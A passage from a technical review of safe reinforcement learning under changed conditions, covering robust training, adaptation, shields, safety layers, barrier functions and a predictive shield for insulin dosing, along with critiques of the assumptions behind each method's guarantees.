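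The guarantee of safety in the real environment holds if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term. This requires a large enough weight on the penalty, but the right weight depends on L and the real error, and the designer knows neither. As and colleagues also assume that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulated ones. If all the simulated versions leave out the same effect and agree with one another, the penalty can be small exactly where the simulator is wrong. In the simulated race-car test, the training simulator left out effects that were present in the test, and SPiDR was the only method to meet the limit. SPiDR can therefore tolerate some shared errors, but one test doesn't show how large they can be.

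The theory places no limit on how much reward the agent may lose. If the simulations disagree about a route, the agent may avoid it even when it is safe and would earn a high reward.

### Adapting to the new conditions

Robust training reduces the agent's reward in every environment to prepare it for the worst one. An agent that could recognize its environment would need to be cautious only where necessary. In the last row of the earlier table, such an agent uses A in 68% of episodes when A costs 32 and in 39.5% when A costs 48. It earns more reward on average than the worst-case policy, and its mean cost never exceeds the limit. However, these results require the agent to know A's cost before it acts.

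Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, infer such information from the agent's recent experience. Before policy training, a set of neural networks g₁ to g_k learns from recorded data how the environment can behave. The agent then predicts its next state as

b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

and chooses the coefficients b₁ to b_k that best fit its latest transitions. On a slippery floor, the best fit has different coefficients from those on a dry one. The policy receives the coefficients as extra inputs, so its behavior can change with the conditions although its parameters stay fixed.

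Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues ran experiments on the Point and Car robots from Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of zero. In training, they varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction, drawing values between 0.3 and 1.7. In testing, they used values outside that range, between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and added more obstacles. CPO and Sauté RL kept their costs low but lost return. The other existing methods gave erratic results, though all of them received the true hidden values as inputs. Apparently, a policy that receives a parameter's true value can still fail if it never trained on similar values, although the extra obstacles may explain some of the failures.

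The new method balanced return and cost better, but its full version also penalizes risky actions during training and uses a shield at run time. A version with the training penalty but no shield also performed well, though less consistently. The results therefore don't isolate the benefit of inferring the hidden values. The method also needs recorded data that cover the relevant conditions, and the agent has to observe the new dynamics for a while before it can fit them, so the inference can't prevent a crash caused by the first skid on ice.

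Sometimes the dynamics stay the same and only the cost changes, as when someone moves an obstacle. A standard cost critic then has to relearn the expected future cost of every action, because it has merged two kinds of knowledge, where actions lead and what those places cost. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, keep the two apart. Their method, SafeDSR, learns the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′ after taking action a in state s, written M(s, a, s′). The expected future cost is then

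Σ M(s, a, s′) c(s′), summed over all states s′.

Suppose a robot that turns left spends, on average, ten steps in one corridor and two in another. If a spill that costs 1 per step moves from the second corridor to the first, the expected cost of turning left rises from 2 to 10. The robot can calculate this without relearning how to move. SafeDSR uses neural networks to replace the individual states with learned features and estimates the cost as a weighted sum of those features, so when the costs change, it mainly has to relearn the weights.

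In a small two-dimensional grid world, SafeDSR adapted to changed costs within a few interactions and otherwise performed about as well as established algorithms. The method relies on unchanged dynamics and on features that can represent the new cost. The visit counts also describe the old policy, so if the robot now avoids the first corridor, its later movements change and it has to relearn M as well.

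## Checking and overriding actions at run time

Robust training and adaptation are both meant to produce a policy that chooses safe actions under new conditions, but neither makes an unsafe action impossible. Many robot policies draw their actions from a normal distribution, which gives every range of actions some probability. If the chance of an unsafe action is one in 1,000 at each step, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes contain at least one. A shield is a separate component that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those that fail the check. Safety then depends mainly on whether the check is correct, and less on how well the policy was trained.

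### Shields, safety layers and barrier functions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh and colleagues start with a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. The designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. The model lists every state that could follow each action but need not give their probabilities.

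1. An algorithm marks every state that breaks the rule.
2. It also marks any state in which every action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
3. At run time, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

Suppose a robot must never run out of battery away from its charger, and each move uses one unit of charge. If the robot is three moves away with four units left, a move away from the charger would leave it four moves away with three units, too few to return. A shield would block that move, even though the battery would not run out until later. A shield can either list the permitted actions before the agent chooses or correct an unsafe choice afterwards.

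If the agent starts in an unmarked state and the model includes every transition that occurs in the real environment, the agent can't break the rule, however bad its policy is. The hard part is building the model, because twenty yes-or-no facts already give over a million states, and the guarantee no longer holds if the designer overlooks one possible transition.

Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed a safety layer for continuous actions, such as motor forces, in 2018. It needs a model of how an action a changes a safety signal c, such as a robot's tilt, over one step. A neural network learns this from recorded data in the form

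next c ≈ c + g(s)ᵀa,

where g(s) gives the effect of each component of the action in state s. When the policy proposes an action a₀, the layer replaces it with the nearest action whose predicted signal is within the limit C. With one constraint, this action is

a = a₀ − max(0, (c + gᵀa₀ − C)/(gᵀg)) g.

If the tilt is 5°, the limit is 10° and g is (2, 1), each unit of the first force adds 2° of tilt and each unit of the second adds 1°, so forces of 3 and 4 would tilt the robot to 15°. The safety layer reduces the forces to 1 and 3, which lowers the predicted tilt to the 10° limit. PCPO uses a similar projection, but applies it to the policy during training, while the safety layer applies it to each action during use.

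Violations are impossible if the linear model is exact and some action satisfies the constraint at every step. The second condition can fail because the layer checks only one step ahead. A car driving fast towards a wall may satisfy its distance limit now but have no action that will satisfy it a moment later.

A control barrier function deals with this by limiting how quickly the agent may approach danger. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Using a model of the dynamics, the controller then permits only actions for which

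h′ + α(h) ≥ 0,

where h′ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If the proposed action fails this test, the controller typically uses the nearest one that passes. Unlike the barrier penalties in training, this rule applies to every action.

Let h be a robot's distance from a wall in meters, and let α(h) = 0.5h be its maximum approach speed in meters per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 meters per second from 4 meters away, but only at 0.5 meters per second from 1 meter away, so it never reaches the wall. This works if the robot can change its speed instantly. If it can brake at only 2 meters per second squared, it needs 4 meters to stop from a speed of 4 meters per second, so h must be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance.

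The guarantee requires an accurate model, a start in the safe set, and a valid h. An h is valid if every safe state has at least one available action that passes the test. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues note that a valid barrier is often hard to learn when the dynamics are uncertain or vary, because learning one usually requires an explicit model or reliable bounds on the hidden parameters.

### A hard override against a learned penalty

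*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared a hard override with a Lagrangian penalty on three simulated balancing tasks: an inverted pendulum, a pole on a cart (CartPole) and a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. The agent chose a control force and how long to hold it before acting again. It earned more reward for acting less often, which reduces communication but gives an unstable machine more time to tip over.

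Their override is a form of run-time assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted backup when the learned policy seems unsafe. Before each action, the monitor predicts the tilt at the end of the interval:

predicted tilt = q + τq′ + ½τ²q″,

where τ is the length of the interval, q is the current tilt, q′ is its speed and q″ is its acceleration under a linear model. If the prediction exceeds the limit, which is 8.6° for the pendulum, a conventional controller takes over for the shortest permitted interval. The Lagrangian agent used the same prediction but received a penalty instead of an override.

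The table gives the share of steps in which the real tilt exceeded the limit, averaged over three training runs, and the mean interval between actions at the best checkpoint. Haroon and colleagues picked that checkpoint by average reward per step.

| Task | Lagrangian, best checkpoint | Lagrangian, end of training | Override, both | Interval, Lagrangian | Interval, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
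| Pendulum | 8.0% | 43.5% | 0% | 0.304 s | 0.385 s |
| CartPole | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.149 s | 0.308 s |
| Quadrotor | 35.4% | 59.4% | 0% | 0.188 s | 0.281 s |

The agent with the override also acted less often, so safety did not reduce efficiency. When Haroon and colleagues trained without the override and its penalty, the mean interval between actions on Pendulum fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds. They argue that a hard override lets the agent commit to long intervals, whereas a soft penalty makes it choose shorter ones as a precaution.

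But the Lagrangian agent was a weak baseline. Its multiplier was meant to keep predicted violations to 1% of steps, but at the best checkpoint violations occurred on 6% of steps on Pendulum and 35% on Quadrotor, so training failed to meet even this average limit. The three Pendulum runs also ended very differently. Given their mean and standard deviation, at least one must have violated the constraint on more than 95% of steps and another on fewer than 16%. The CartPole figures understate the problem because an episode ends as soon as the pole passes the limit, so it can contain only one violating step. Many episodes under the final Lagrangian policy ended early.

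The results also depended on the learning algorithm. These agents used DQN, which chooses from a fixed list of actions. On a fourth task, controlling a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, both methods used SAC. The Lagrangian agent had no violations on this task, and its mean interval was slightly longer than that of the agent with the override.

Haroon and colleagues write that the override rules out violations by construction, but they prove only that a combined measure of tilt, speed and position does not increase on the linear model if the backup controller stays within its force limits. As they acknowledge, the tilt alone may still grow for a moment. Suppose the pendulum is at 8.5° and tipping outwards at 29° per second. The monitor could have allowed the action that led there, because the predicted tilt was below 8.6°. Even if the backup applies full torque, the tilt reaches about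 9.7° after 0.05 seconds. The design does not exclude such states, though they may be rare, since Haroon and colleagues observed no violations in their evaluations.

An override also needs a working backup. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, holding each backup command for the shortest interval could enlarge a deviation by 19% per step, or almost sixfold in ten steps. The trained policy never triggered the override in these tests, so the weakness had no effect.

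The three simpler tasks give better evidence about changed conditions. When the cart and pole were 30% lighter than in the monitor's model, the override took control on 14% of steps and the mean interval fell by 37%, but the system remained stable.

### A predictive shield for diabetes treatment

The diabetes study from the previous section, in which every competent algorithm did worse on unseen patients, also tested a shield that needs no retraining. The shield works as follows at each five-minute step.

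1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield strongly favors a snack and penalizes every dose of insulin.
2. If glucose is at least 80, the shield takes the insulin doses that the policy rates most likely and pairs each with every possible meal size.
3. A neural network predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair. It adapts to the patient by fitting a weighted sum of learned patterns to earlier readings.
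4. The shield penalizes any pair whose lowest predicted glucose is under 80 or whose highest is above a threshold somewhat below 180. The safe range is 70 to 180, so the shield keeps a margin at both ends.

The table shows how much the shield changed, in percentage points, time in range and then glucose variability on unseen patients. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, and lower is better.

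| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 / −2.6 | +13.5 / −6.7 | +5.2 / −2.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 / −3.2 | +14.2 / −5.5 | +4.5 / +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 / −3.9 | +12.7 / −0.8 | +0.9 / +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 / −0.4 | +4.1 / −0.8 | +0.7 / +5.5 |
| CUP | −0.2 / −0.7 | +4.2 / +0.5 | +3.7 / −3.9 |
| PCPO | −0.1 / −3.6 | +2.0 / −0.1 | +2.9 / −0.5 |

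The shield helped most for type 2 patients with a pump. CPO with the shield kept their glucose in range 95% of the time. The shield mostly chooses among actions that the policy proposes, so it did little for PCPO, whose policies had already failed in training.

In patients without a pump, variability rose under three of the algorithms. Kwon and colleagues attribute the increase to rescue snacks, which raise glucose sharply, and consider it acceptable when the overall risk falls. This defense is fair for PPO-Lagrangian, whose risk index fell by 1.1, but weaker for RCPO, whose risk index fell by less than 0.1 while variability rose by 5 points.

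They also tested a simpler shield modeled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It forces a snack when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces an insulin dose when glucose is above 250 unless enough insulin is still active. The next table compares the two shields for PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 patients.

| Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
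|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

The fixed rules prevented slightly more low-glucose events than the predictive shield, but made high glucose seven times as common as with no shield. A forced dose can push glucose too low, which triggers a snack, which pushes it up again. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they can cause these swings because insulin and food take effect slowly and the rules respond only to the current state. Fixed rules can still work better when the policy is very poor. For PCPO in patients without a pump, they raised time in range from 43% to 47%, compared with 45% for the predictive shield.

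Prediction takes a lot of computing time. An evaluation of CPO took 11 seconds without a shield, 34 with the fixed rules and 346 with the predictive shield. This slowdown may be acceptable when decisions are five minutes apart, but a robot that acts many times a second would need a much faster check.

### What the theorem assumes

Kwon and colleagues prove that the predictive shield keeps real glucose above 70 with probability at least 1 − α under two conditions. First, with at least that probability, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the prediction period. Second, the shield permits only actions whose predicted glucose stays above 70 + ε. For example, if ε = 10, the shield requires predictions above 80, so real glucose stays above 70 whenever the predictor overestimates by no more than 10. The upper limit works the same way.

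The theorem takes the predictor's reliability as given, and Kwon and colleagues do not measure α. They chose the 10 mg/dL margin because it is about twice the typical prediction error of 4.4 mg/dL, but the theorem concerns the largest error over 24 predictions. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds the margin is about 1% when all 24 are perfectly correlated and 25% when they are independent.

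The probability also covers predictions for actions the shield blocks, not only those it permits. If α is 5% and the shield permits a certain dose in a quarter of cases, all of the bad predictions could fall in that quarter, because overestimates make risky doses look acceptable. Up to 20% of the permitted doses could then be unsafe.

The actual shield is also weaker than the one in the theorem, because it subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from a risky action's logit (the score that the policy converts into a probability) instead of removing the action. If the shield penalizes only one action, and that action had a probability of 90%, a penalty of 5 still leaves it with a probability of 5.7%. If the shield penalizes every action equally, the probabilities do not change. The shield also checks only the most likely doses, so penalizing them makes unchecked doses more likely.

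The shield makes no predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small prediction errors there led to repeated, unnecessary snacks. No action could pass the test in this range anyway, since the current reading is already under the threshold of 80. The simulator blocks insulin below 70, and another rule discourages large doses above 70, but between 70 and 80 the policy can still give insulin without a prediction. The guarantee therefore does not cover the range where a wrong dose is most likely to cause low glucose.

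### Shielding under hidden changes

The adaptive shield of Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) uses the prediction method from the previous section, which infers hidden properties such as friction from recent movements. It also adjusts its safety margin to the size of recent prediction errors.

1. If the robot is too far from any obstacle to reach it in one step, the policy acts without further checks.
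2. Otherwise, the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts where the robot and the obstacles will be after each one.
3. It computes a score for each action, which is the predicted clearance minus twice an error bound Γ. The factor of two covers errors in the positions of both the robot and the obstacle.
4. It picks at random among the best actions with a positive score. If no score is positive, it uses the highest.

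The bound Γ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to set a margin for the next prediction. With 99 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, Γ is the 98th smallest error. If the predicted clearance is 0.3 meters and Γ is 0.1, the score is 0.1 and the action passes. If predictions worsen on a slippery floor and Γ rises to 0.2, the same action fails.

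Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + e(1 − δ),

where δ is the failure rate of the error bound and e is the share of steps at which no action passes. With δ = 2%, the bound allows 20 unsafe steps per 1,000 even if a safe action is always available. If none passes at 5% of steps, it allows 69. The guarantee therefore limits an average, and nothing in the method keeps e small, because the shield typically looks only one or two steps ahead.

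The shield also applies no margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects errors. A long-run average does not reflect this period, but the period is a tenth of a 1,000-step episode and comes when the robot has the least data about its new conditions.

In the earlier tests with unfamiliar dynamics, the shield also did well without the training penalty on risky actions. The results during training are less clear. The shield and penalty together had a lower rate of unsafe steps than plain RCPO in 19 of 32 combinations of task and number of candidate actions. Drawing more candidates did not consistently help, which Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues attribute partly to prediction errors that make the safety scores unreliable. The shield added 5% to 45% to the running time.

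### When the predictor meets new conditions

One objection to shields is that they only move the problem of distribution shift from the policy to the predictor, and the diabetes study supports this. The predictor's mean absolute error was 2.8 mg/dL in the main evaluation, but ranged from 8 to 30 mg/dL across patient groups in a separate test on unseen data. The average error exceeded the 10 mg/dL margin in five of the nine groups, and was three times the margin in children with type 1 diabetes. Adapting the predictor to each patient reduced the error by at most 10%.

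The shield still improved treatment for most algorithms. The theorem requires a reliable bound on the forecast error, but a roughly correct ranking of doses by danger may be enough to improve treatment in practice, and a forecast can provide that without being accurate to within 10 mg/dL.

A predictor is also easier to check than a policy, because the next reading shows how wrong each forecast was. An agent can use these errors to widen its safety margin within an episode, as the adaptive shield does. Estimating a policy's expected cost under new conditions takes many episodes, and the harm occurs during those episodes. The safety rule often stays the same under new conditions. For example, a glucose level of 50 is as dangerous for a new patient as it was for the patient in training.

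These advantages depend on the change being visible in recent data. Kwon and colleagues warn that users may rely on a shield too much, and that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. The first such event can't be predicted from past errors. The danger is greatest when the policy and the predictor were trained in the same simulator, because both can be wrong about an effect the simulator leaves out.

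Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues recommend treating a shield as one of several safety measures and reporting how often it intervenes. A rising rate can show that conditions have changed since training, as when the lighter cart and pole led to more overrides. A low rate is less informative, because the shield doesn't intervene when its predictor misses a danger.
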